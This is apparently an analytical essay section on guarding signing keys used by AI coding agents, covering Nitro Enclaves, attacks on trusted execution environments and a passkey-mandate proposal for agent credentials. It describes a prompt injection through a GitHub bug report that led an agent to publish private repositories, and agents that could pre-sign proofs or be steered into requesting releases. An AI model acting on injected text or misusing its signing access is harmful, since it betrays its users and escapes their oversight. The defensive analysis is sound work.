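According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the enclave has no lasting storage and no outside network connection, and nobody can log in to it. It can exchange messages only with its parent instance, over a local channel called a vsock. The Nitro hypervisor isolates the enclave from its parent the same way it isolates different customers' instances from each other, so a root user on the parent can't read the enclave's memory.

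AWS uses attested key release to get a key to a program with no disk and no network. If the company built the key into the enclave's image, the file the enclave starts from, the key would pass through ordinary machines that an attacker may control.

### How the key service decides

Remote attestation is a signed statement from trusted hardware or a hypervisor about which code is running, which a distant party can check. In this case, the distant party is AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which keeps customers' master keys and uses them on request. Suppose a company has a signing key that KMS has encrypted under a master key. The enclave gets it like this:

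1. **Measurement.** The company builds the enclave's image, which contains an operating system, libraries and the signing program. The build tool prints the image's SHA-384 fingerprint, known as PCR0.
2. **Policy.** The company adds a rule to its master key: decrypt only for an enclave whose PCR0 equals this value.
3. **Statement.** The enclave starts, makes a fresh key pair and asks the hypervisor for an attestation document. The hypervisor fills in the measurements, the time and the enclave's new public key, then signs the document.
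4. **Request.** The enclave sends KMS the document and the encrypted signing key. A proxy on the parent carries the traffic but can't read it, because the encrypted session runs between the enclave and KMS.
5. **Release.** KMS checks the hypervisor's signature and compares PCR0 with the rule. If they match, it decrypts the signing key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.
6. **Use.** The enclave decrypts the signing key with its private key, which exists only in its own memory.

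An attacker with root on the parent can record all of this and replay the attestation document, but KMS will again encrypt its response so that only the original enclave can read it. If the attacker starts a different enclave, the hypervisor will measure it correctly, PCR0 won't match, and KMS will refuse the request. Starting the genuine image in debug mode lets the parent read the enclave's console, but the hypervisor then fills the measurements with zeros, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, so KMS will refuse that request too.

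KMS can also create the signing key. AWS describes an operation that generates a key pair and returns two copies of the private key, one encrypted to the enclave and one encrypted under the master key for storage. The parent can keep the second copy on its ordinary disk, and nobody has to handle the key in readable form.

AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* lists five operations that a company can restrict to attested code, and signing is not among them. The company therefore can't keep the signing key in KMS and require attestation for each signature. It has to release the key to the enclave and have the program there sign.

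### A release key beside a coding agent

A company's coding agent might prepare software releases on an AWS instance, while an enclave on the same instance holds the signing key. Customers' computers accept a release as genuine if it is signed with that key. If the enclave signs whatever arrives over the vsock, it is a signing oracle, as DigiNotar's HSMs were, and anyone with root on the parent instance can get a backdoored release signed.

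The advantage of an enclave is that the company can run its own checks where the key is held. Here, the signing program contains the public key of a release manager, who keeps the matching private key on another computer.

1. The agent builds release 42 and computes its fingerprint, h.
2. The manager reviews the release on the other computer and signs an approval containing h, the number 42 and an expiry time.
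3. The agent passes h and the approval to the enclave.
4. The enclave checks the manager's signature, the fingerprint and the expiry time, then signs h with the release key.

If root on the parent submits a backdoored build, its fingerprint won't match any approval, and the enclave won't sign it. Changing the signing program to skip the check changes PCR0, so the altered program never gets the key. The attacker can resubmit an approved release, but gets only another signature on a file the manager has already accepted. The approval's expiry time keeps the attacker from doing this months later, when the release may have a known flaw. The enclave can read the time from a fresh attestation document, which the hypervisor timestamps, instead of relying on the parent's clock.

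The approval is useful only if the manager reviews what is actually submitted. If the manager views the release through a page that the agent's machine serves, an attacker on that machine can show one thing and submit another, as happened to Bybit's signers.

An attacker with root on the parent can still delay, drop or change messages, or stop the enclave, even without getting anything signed. They can also impersonate the enclave, a risk described in Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). A fake signature would fail the customer's check, but anyone who sends the enclave a secret should ask for an attestation first.

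### Restarting the enclave to reset its memory

A limit on the number of signatures is harder to enforce inside an enclave than it looks. The enclave has no lasting storage, so a counter in its memory starts from zero each time it restarts, and root on the parent can restart it at will. If the program allows 15 signatures a day and a restart takes 30 seconds, then in half an hour an attacker can get

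60 restarts × 15 signatures = 900 signatures.

Saving the counter on the parent's disk doesn't solve this, even if it's encrypted, because a root user can restore an older copy. The counter has to be kept on another machine, or the design has to work without one, as the manager's approvals do.

The restarts would at least leave a trace, because each new enclave has to request the key from KMS. AWS can record those requests, including the enclave's measurements, in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. An attacker with root on the parent instance can't edit that log unless the instance's permissions allow it. But CloudTrail records releases of the key, not signatures, so an enclave that gets the key once and signs 10,000 files produces a single entry. To create the kind of record DigiNotar lacked, the signing program would have to send a record of each signature to an outside log before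 returning the signature.

Ending access also takes two steps. The company has to remove PCR0 from the policy so that KMS releases no more copies of the release key, and then stop any enclave that already has a copy, because it can go on signing until then. If the enclave kept its copy secret, the company doesn't have to replace the key.

### Who can still undo the protection

The measurement identifies the image but doesn't show that the image is safe. If a poisoned package gets into the build, as in the TanStack attack, the hypervisor will measure the poisoned image, and KMS will release the key to it if the company has approved that measurement. Trail of Bits advises treating a compromise of any component of an enclave as a compromise of the whole enclave. The signing program should therefore be small, the agent should never run inside the enclave, and the company should build the image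 somewhere the agent can't reach.

A rule based on PCR0 also has to change with every update to the program. AWS recommends a more flexible rule that checks the certificate that signed the image, known as PCR8, and the role, or set of permissions, that the company has assigned to the parent. This saves work, but anyone who gets the image-signing key can then build an enclave that KMS will accept, including one that prints the release key. Following AWS's instructions produces that image-signing key as an ordinary file. If the file is on the agent's machine, the design has the same problem as in the OpenClaw case.

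Anyone who can edit the key policy can add a measurement of their own or delete the attestation rule. If the master key accepts permissions from the account's general access system as well as from its own policy, any administrator of that system can also bypass the rule, according to *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* by Anjuna, a company that sells enclave software. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for mistakes, rates a missing attestation rule as high severity, because a compromised parent that has permission to decrypt could then obtain the key without the enclave.

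The company also has to trust AWS, which controls the hypervisor, the key service and the authority that certifies attestations. Nitro Enclaves protects a key from the parent, but not from the hypervisor. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* says that authority's root certificate lasts 30 years, and the hypervisor signs attestations with the elliptic curve P-384. NIST plans to disallow elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, so AWS will need to replace the signature scheme long before the certificate expires.

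### Chips that encrypt their own memory

Some customers don't want to trust the cloud provider either. Han, Yun and colleagues argue in *Scalable and Secure Virtualization of HSM with ScaleTrust* that a cloud key service can't protect customers from an insider who controls access to the HSM and its logs. They place a program between the customer and the HSM and protect that program with SGX, a feature of Intel processors.

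SGX isolates part of one program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to graphics processors (GPUs). These are all called trusted execution environments (TEEs). The processor encrypts the protected memory and holds a key for signing attestations, so a customer can, in principle, trust the chipmaker without trusting whoever runs the server. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found the three companies' products in use across cloud services, AI, finance and defence contracting.

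In the autumn of 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could get Intel's attestation key, which Han and colleagues had assumed was out of an attacker's reach.

### Three attacks with a device on the memory slot

Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its slot. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Some of the WireTap researchers then extended the work to newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build the paper's interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

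| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

WireTap took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Battering RAM may be more worrying for a data centre. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* notes that the attacker needs access to the server only once, to install the modified module, and can then steal data remotely. A dishonest technician could install the module during a repair.

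All three depend on the same design choice. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means that

ciphertext = E(key, address, data),

with nothing in the formula that changes from one write to the next. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still see repetitions, and Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from them.

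Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its memory encryption included a value that changed with every write. It could protect only 512 MB of memory, whereas the server version can protect 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

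### What a copied attestation key allows

Intel's attestation for SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-certified key in each server. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without any protection in place.

This defeats attested key release. Suppose a key service gives a signing key to any machine that presents a valid TDX report with the approved measurement. The attacker writes a report on an ordinary laptop, copies in that measurement, adds their own public key and signs the report with the stolen attestation key. The signature and measurement pass the service's checks, so it encrypts the signing key to the attacker's public key. As with Storm-0558's tokens, the report is false but has a genuine signature. An attestation key stolen from one server is enough, even if the victim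 doesn't use that server, because the service accepts any chip that Intel has certified.

The researchers tried this on real systems, including BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could have read its configuration secrets and traded ahead of its users without being detected.

The TEE.fail researchers got past Nvidia's protection without copying a key from an Nvidia GPU. A forged TDX report let them present a GPU attestation from another computer as their own, and they ran GPU work with no protection while passing the checks. Anyone who relied on such an attestation to send private data to an AI model would have had no assurance that the data stayed secret.

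AMD's latest server processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the memory connection directly. On one of these machines, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine. This result matters most for a signing service, because the attacker gets the key without having to fake an attestation. The researchers also took a node's private key from the enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain system for private contracts, and used it to obtain the master key shared by all the network's nodes.

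### When "out of scope" is a good enough answer

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also indicated to the researchers that an update couldn't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

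When a fix is possible, the vendors may release one even for an attack they consider out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a different SEV-SNP attack that also needed physical access, though it considered that attack out of scope too, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

The vendors' answer is good enough for a company that rents confidential virtual machines from a large cloud provider and is mainly worried about a remote attacker with root on its agent's machine, because that attacker can't reach the memory slots. It's also reasonable for Microsoft, which moved its token signing into confidential virtual machines and runs its own data centres.

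Attestation isn't enough when the person in possession of the server may be the attacker. Many blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. A company that rents GPUs from a little-known supplier faces a similar risk. Flashbots, a research company that works on Ethereum, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a major data centre or a garage.

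Several proposals try to supply the missing information. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would add evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* would add an endorsement by an organisation. These measures seem worth having, but they bring back some of the trust in the operator that the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

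### Software attacks on AMD's protection in 2026

In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that breaks SEV-SNP without physical access to the hardware, so AMD can't dismiss it as a physical attack. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that it let a malicious cloud host read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products and announces fixes.

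Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a problem that is harder to fix in AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD designed these chips so that a break in old firmware wouldn't endanger attestations from newer firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed R, and firmware of version v gets a value made by hashing R repeatedly:

S(v) = H applied 255 − v times to R.

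Version 20 gets R hashed 235 times, and version 10 gets R hashed 245 times. An attacker who breaks version 10 would have to reverse ten hashes to get version 20's value, which is infeasible. But anyone with R can compute the value for every version. Shen and Qin extracted R using software alone, so they could produce a valid report claiming any firmware version.

AMD responded that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that firmware updates have blocked that first step since 2021. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the server can reinstall the old firmware, extract R, and then issue reports that claim the newest version. Customers rely on those reports to learn which firmware is running, so a cautious customer would have to reject Milan processors or accept only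 particular ones whose history it trusts.

Intel's TDX is also exposed to software attacks. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied what a host can learn about a protected virtual machine from side effects such as its pattern of memory faults. They note that most deployments leave such leaks out of their threat model, which leaves application developers to guard against them. A signing program in a confidential virtual machine therefore needs cryptographic code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key.

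These software attacks require control of the physical host. An attacker with root in a rented virtual machine doesn't have that control, but a dishonest provider does, and confidential virtual machines are supposed to protect customers from such a provider.

### Nitro was not among the systems tested

Chuang and colleagues report results for Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but none for Nitro Enclaves, and nobody appears to have published a similar attack on Nitro. The forged reports wouldn't work on Nitro, because KMS accepts attestations signed by AWS's own system, which a stolen Intel key can't produce. The SEV-SNP flaws don't carry over directly either, since Nitro relies on the hypervisor to isolate enclaves and works the same way on Intel, AMD and AWS's own processors.

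That doesn't make Nitro resistant to physical attack. Someone who could attach a device to the right AWS server might well be able to read an enclave's memory, and AWS doesn't promise protection against this in its description of enclaves. The main obstacle is getting to the server, because AWS offers enclaves only in its own cloud regions and doesn't support them on Outposts, the AWS equipment that customers install in their own buildings. A genuine Nitro attestation is therefore also fairly good evidence of where the machine is, which an Intel or AMD attestation doesn't provide.

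## Device credentials that cannot be copied: the Agent Authenticator proposal, 2026

Enclaves suit the few keys that a company values most. An agent also logs in to everyday services such as code-hosting sites and package registries, usually with a bearer secret. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal tokens. Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposes giving each agent keys that it can use but nobody can copy, under limits that a person has signed. The proposal builds on mechanisms that browsers and apps already use to log people in.

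### Passkeys and the cookies that follow them

A passkey is a key pair that replaces the password for one website. The private key stays on the user's device, often in secure hardware such as a TPM. To log the user in, the site sends a fresh challenge, the user confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. The browser supplies the site's address, and the device uses only the key made for that address, so a fake site at another address can't get a signature that the real site would accept.

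An agent working alone can't use a passkey, because every login needs a gesture from a person. Passkeys also protect only the login. Weeden and Ho (2025) point out in *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication* that after login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, and a service gives an app an access token. Both are normally bearer secrets, and criminals have turned to stealing them as passkeys make other attacks harder.

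Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a draft web standard from Google, protects session cookies. When the user logs in, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and sends the site the public key. The site issues a cookie that soon expires, and the browser has to sign a challenge with the private key to get the next one. Malware can still copy the cookie, but it can't copy the key needed to renew it.

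### How widely sites used DBSC by late 2026

DBSC was available but not yet common. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that Chrome 146 brought it to Windows users in April 2026 and that session theft at Google fell significantly, but gives no figures for the reduction. In May, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google, 2026) announced that it was on by default for customers of Workspace, Google's office suite.

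Chrome began supporting DBSC on Macs with version 147, but the rollout is gradual. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, found that Google had put some users in a control group that doesn't get it. Corbado, which sells login software, checked other browsers on 3 October and listed Microsoft's Edge 147 as supporting DBSC, but found no support on Linux or phones. Mozilla opposes the standard, and Apple has announced nothing for Safari.

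A month later Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel, said that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported it, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026). Corbado relies on Microsoft's own release note, so it is probably right about Edge. The lack of Linux support matters more for agents, whose cloud sandboxes usually run Linux.

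Few sites outside Google had adopted DBSC. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) describes one of the first, a website-monitoring service that has offered it at every login since 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions used it. Most of the service's users are developers and security professionals, so an ordinary site, with more visitors on phones, would probably see a lower share. Vercel was still rolling DBSC out slowly in November.

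If a browser doesn't support DBSC, the site falls back to an ordinary cookie. Software errors can have the same effect. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes two bugs that turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything appeared to work.

### Access tokens tied to a key

Coding agents mostly use command-line tools and programming interfaces, which don't rely on browser cookies. For these there is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an internet standard published as RFC 9449. It extends OAuth, the usual system for giving software limited access to an account through tokens. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a signed statement, called a proof, that the client sends with each request:

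proof = sign(private key; method, web address, time, unique number, hash of the access token, server's nonce)

The method is the type of request, such as reading or sending data. A nonce is a value that the server chooses and the client must include, but using one is optional in DPoP. The service ties each token it issues to the client's public key, then accepts the token only with a new proof signed by the matching private key. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot use it without that private key.

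A DPoP proof covers the address of a request but not its contents. Developers also have to add DPoP to each tool. Vercel, for example, was still working on it for its command-line program in November.

### Signing now for later

Neither mechanism stops an attacker on the device from using the key. *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft from the web standards body W3C, acknowledges that any program running as the user can probably still get signatures. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that under DPoP, while the client is online, an attacker running code in it can create proofs and send requests from either the victim's machine or the attacker's own.

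Under DPoP the client also sets each proof's timestamp, so an attacker can prepare proofs for later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs a batch of future-dated proofs on a bank computer, then uses them on another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. The service can then verify only that the caller has a proof, not that the caller has the key. An AI agent that can request signatures could do the same as the employee.

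A server-supplied nonce prevents this:

1. The client sends a request with a proof that has no nonce.
2. The server rejects it and replies with an unpredictable nonce.
3. The client signs a new proof that includes the nonce and tries again.
4. The server accepts only recent nonces and replaces them whenever it chooses.

An attacker can't sign over a nonce that the server has not yet issued. Once the server has supplied a nonce, it must reject proofs without one, or the attacker could leave it out.

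An attacker with root for T = 30 minutes and tokens that last an hour kept access until minute 90 in the earlier example. DPoP without a nonce doesn't shorten that, because the attacker can sign a stack of proofs for the last token before losing control. If the server requires nonces that each last N = 5 minutes,

access ends by T + N = 30 + 5 = minute 35.

Even without a nonce, the attacker can't extend this access to days by saving proofs for future token requests. Those requests might succeed, but using each new token requires proofs that contain its hash, which nobody can compute before the token exists. Post-dated proofs gave 60 hours of access in the earlier example only because the tokens were ordinary bearer tokens.

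A nonce doesn't help if the attacker can get a new key accepted. Many sign-in services don't ask for a password when the user is already logged in. Malware that runs on the machine for a few minutes can start a new session with a key it made itself, then copy that key elsewhere. The W3C draft addresses this by having a second site reuse the key from the user's session with the sign-in service. That protects the user only if the machine was clean when that session began.

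DBSC also gives the site no evidence of where a key is stored, because such evidence could help sites track people. A site therefore can't tell a key in a TPM from one that malware made in software.

### One key for each service and a signed mandate

Ganesan's design requires that evidence. It treats the agent and every program it starts as untrusted. A background program, the authenticator, runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox and keeps the keys in secure hardware. It makes a different key for each agent and each service, so the key for a code-hosting site does not work at a package registry.

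The agent can ask for an action, but the runtime sets the address that the signature is valid for. The runtime is the program that launches the agent and controls its network connections. It reads the address from the live encrypted connection, as a browser does with passkeys. If hidden instructions send the agent to an attacker's server, the authenticator has no key for that address.

Before a key can be used, a person signs a mandate for it. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval each time, the weakest hardware protection allowed and an expiry date. The person signs with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge, so existing passkeys work unchanged. If the mandate allows it, the agent can hand a task to another agent under a new mandate, which can't add services or actions, last longer or accept weaker hardware.

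At registration, the service receives an attestation of the hardware that holds the key. Ganesan reduces the many vendors' formats to four assurance levels:

- **AL0:** the key is in software, like the device key stolen from OpenClaw's folder.
- **AL1:** the key is in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only the identity that a cloud provider gives its machine.
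- **AL2:** the key is in dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, but nothing isolates the software on the host. A developer's laptop would typically reach this level.
- **AL3:** the key is in a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime. A cloud agent could reach this level.

A registry could then demand AL2 and human approval for every release without having to understand each vendor's attestations.

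### Publishing one package

Suppose a developer's agent maintains a package called `tide-tables`. The developer has signed a mandate that lets the agent publish new versions, but each version needs fresh approval.

1. The agent builds version 2.4 and asks to publish it.
2. The runtime connects to the registry and notes its address. The registry sends a single-use challenge.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this registry and this action, that it has not expired and that the hardware still meets the required level.
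4. The authenticator prepares a record containing the registry's address, the challenge, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, the action and a counter that rises with every signature.
5. The authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. The developer approves with a passkey, which signs the hash of that record.
6. The authenticator signs the record with the agent's key and sends it to the registry with the approval.
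7. The registry checks all of this and issues a short-lived token, tied by DPoP to the agent's key. The agent uses it to upload the package.

The approval covers one record, so the agent can't reuse it for version 2.5. The registry's challenge rules out post-dated signatures.

Ganesan's description of the record doesn't include the package file's fingerprint. If the action is only "publish `tide-tables` 2.4", the agent could upload different code after the developer approves, because the DPoP proof doesn't cover the upload's contents either. The registry could prevent this by requiring the fingerprint in the action and checking that it matches the file it receives.

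The developer also depends on the summary to know what the signature will authorise, because a standard passkey prompt shows only which site requested it. Sending the summary to a phone is safer than showing it on the agent's machine, but the authenticator on that machine still writes the text.

The counter is meant to expose copied keys. Suppose the registry last recorded the number 41, and a thief with a copy of the key signs with 42. When the real agent next signs, it also uses 42. The registry detects that the number has not risen and revokes the credential.

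The counter check detects a cloned key only if the real agent signs again after the thief does. It doesn't detect an attacker who gets signatures through the real authenticator, because those signatures advance the genuine counter. Implementers would also need to handle agents that send several requests at once, since two honest requests arriving in the wrong order would look like a clone.

### What Ganesan's four adversaries could do

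An attacker who controls text that the agent reads can make it ask for almost anything. In 2025 a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository got an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents, because one token covered every repository the user could reach. Under Ganesan's design, a mandate limited to named repositories would have contained that attack. At the registry, an attacker could prompt the agent to request a release but couldn't supply the developer's approval. The attacker could still have the agent write a backdoor into the code, which the developer might then approve for release, and could misuse any action that the mandate allows without approval.

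Malicious code running as the agent's user can't copy the keys, and any DPoP token it steals is useless without them. It can ask the authenticator for a signature, but the authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it launched. Ganesan thinks this would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole publishing tokens and used them to infect its victims' packages. That seems right for stolen tokens, since every release would have needed a person's approval. But the same code could alter the files of a release the developer is already expecting, and the summary on the phone might look normal.

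An attacker who runs a server the agent contacts, or who records the agent's traffic, gets very little, because a captured signature is valid for only one address and one challenge and can't be replayed at the registry.

Ganesan's other attacker controls the software image of a cloud sandbox, but not the hardware beneath it. As with Nitro Enclaves, the key service would withhold the key from an image altered after the company approved it, but would release the key to one that was tampered with before approval.

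An agent loses access when its mandate expires, an administrator revokes it, the person's session with the company's sign-in service ends, or a hardware check fails. The authenticator signs a record of each request it grants or refuses and links each record to the previous one. Each signed request carries the latest link, so the services hold evidence that an attacker on the agent's machine can't erase.

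### A design without an implementation

Nobody has built the full system, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how well people cope with it. The security analysis is informal, though Ganesan plans to test the protocol with a formal verification tool such as Tamarin, which searches for attacks systematically. Judging from incident reports, Ganesan rates three of five past incidents as "blocked" and two as "contained".

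The threat model excludes an attacker with administrator or kernel control of a developer's machine, which is a serious omission for a machine that AI agents use. The hardware would still prevent the attacker from copying the key, but most desktop operating systems can't attest which process asked for a signature. The authenticator checks this in ordinary software, and Ganesan acknowledges that an administrator-level attacker can defeat the check. The attacker could then get signatures for every action that the mandate allows without fresh approval.

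Fresh approval depends on people reading what they approve, and people often approved harmful requests in the studies discussed alongside the keystore experiment. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that when agents ask too often, users learn to click "allow" by reflex. Ganesan limits approvals to actions listed in the mandate, which should reduce their number, but leaves it to future user studies to test whether people read them.

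The assurance levels are only as reliable as the hardware makers' attestations. AL3 includes Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, and the TEE.fail researchers forged Intel attestations. A registry that trusts AL3 more than AL2 could therefore give its highest rating to a server the attacker owns. Because the levels don't show which vendor made the chip, the registry would also depend on whoever assigns them to downgrade a compromised chip.

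The proposal also depends on the signature algorithm. The published examples for both DPoP and DBSC use ES256, which relies on P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects. The chips that hold the keys may be hard to update.

### Where the standards bodies have got to

Ganesan wants the design to work with protocols that services already run. An agent could use it through OAuth, Git and SSH, or the Model Context Protocol. For services that support none of these, the authenticator could fetch a legacy token through an intermediary and hide it from the model, but it would record the action at AL1 or lower.

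The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, is working from the same premise. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) combines OAuth with an IETF group's work on how programs in different systems prove their identity to each other, and proposes no new protocol. The group's work was unfinished in mid-2026, when the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts, including one for the basic architecture.

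According to Ganesan, the IETF draft treats agents like any other program and doesn't tie their keys to a device or to a person's passkey. Other IETF drafts each come closer on one point. One makes keys in a TPM usable only while a verified user is present, and another gives every agent its own key to sign every request with. Ganesan knows of no product that combines a key in attested hardware with a mandate signed by passkey. Most of the proposal's parts already exist, so this combination is its main new idea.

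The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is the natural body to develop such a standard. In April 2026 it announced a working group on authentication for agents, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Among other things, the group aims to let users authorise an agent without exposing their credentials, and to let services check that the agent is acting within the limits its user set. A separate group, chaired by Mastercard and Visa, is working on payments by agents. NIST's blog post described FIDO's work on agent authenticators as "still in early phases".

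In October, Meta and the software company Sierra published a draft Personal Agent Protocol, which lets a business verify an agent and issue it a session tied to the agent's key. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes a product that supports the draft, using DPoP tokens and approvals sent to the customer's phone. According to the same announcement, businesses' current alternatives are to block agents, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse in September, or to let an agent log in with the customer's password, which leaves no record that an agent was involved.

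NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and is still seeking feedback on the project's scope, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has not decided whether to build a demonstration.
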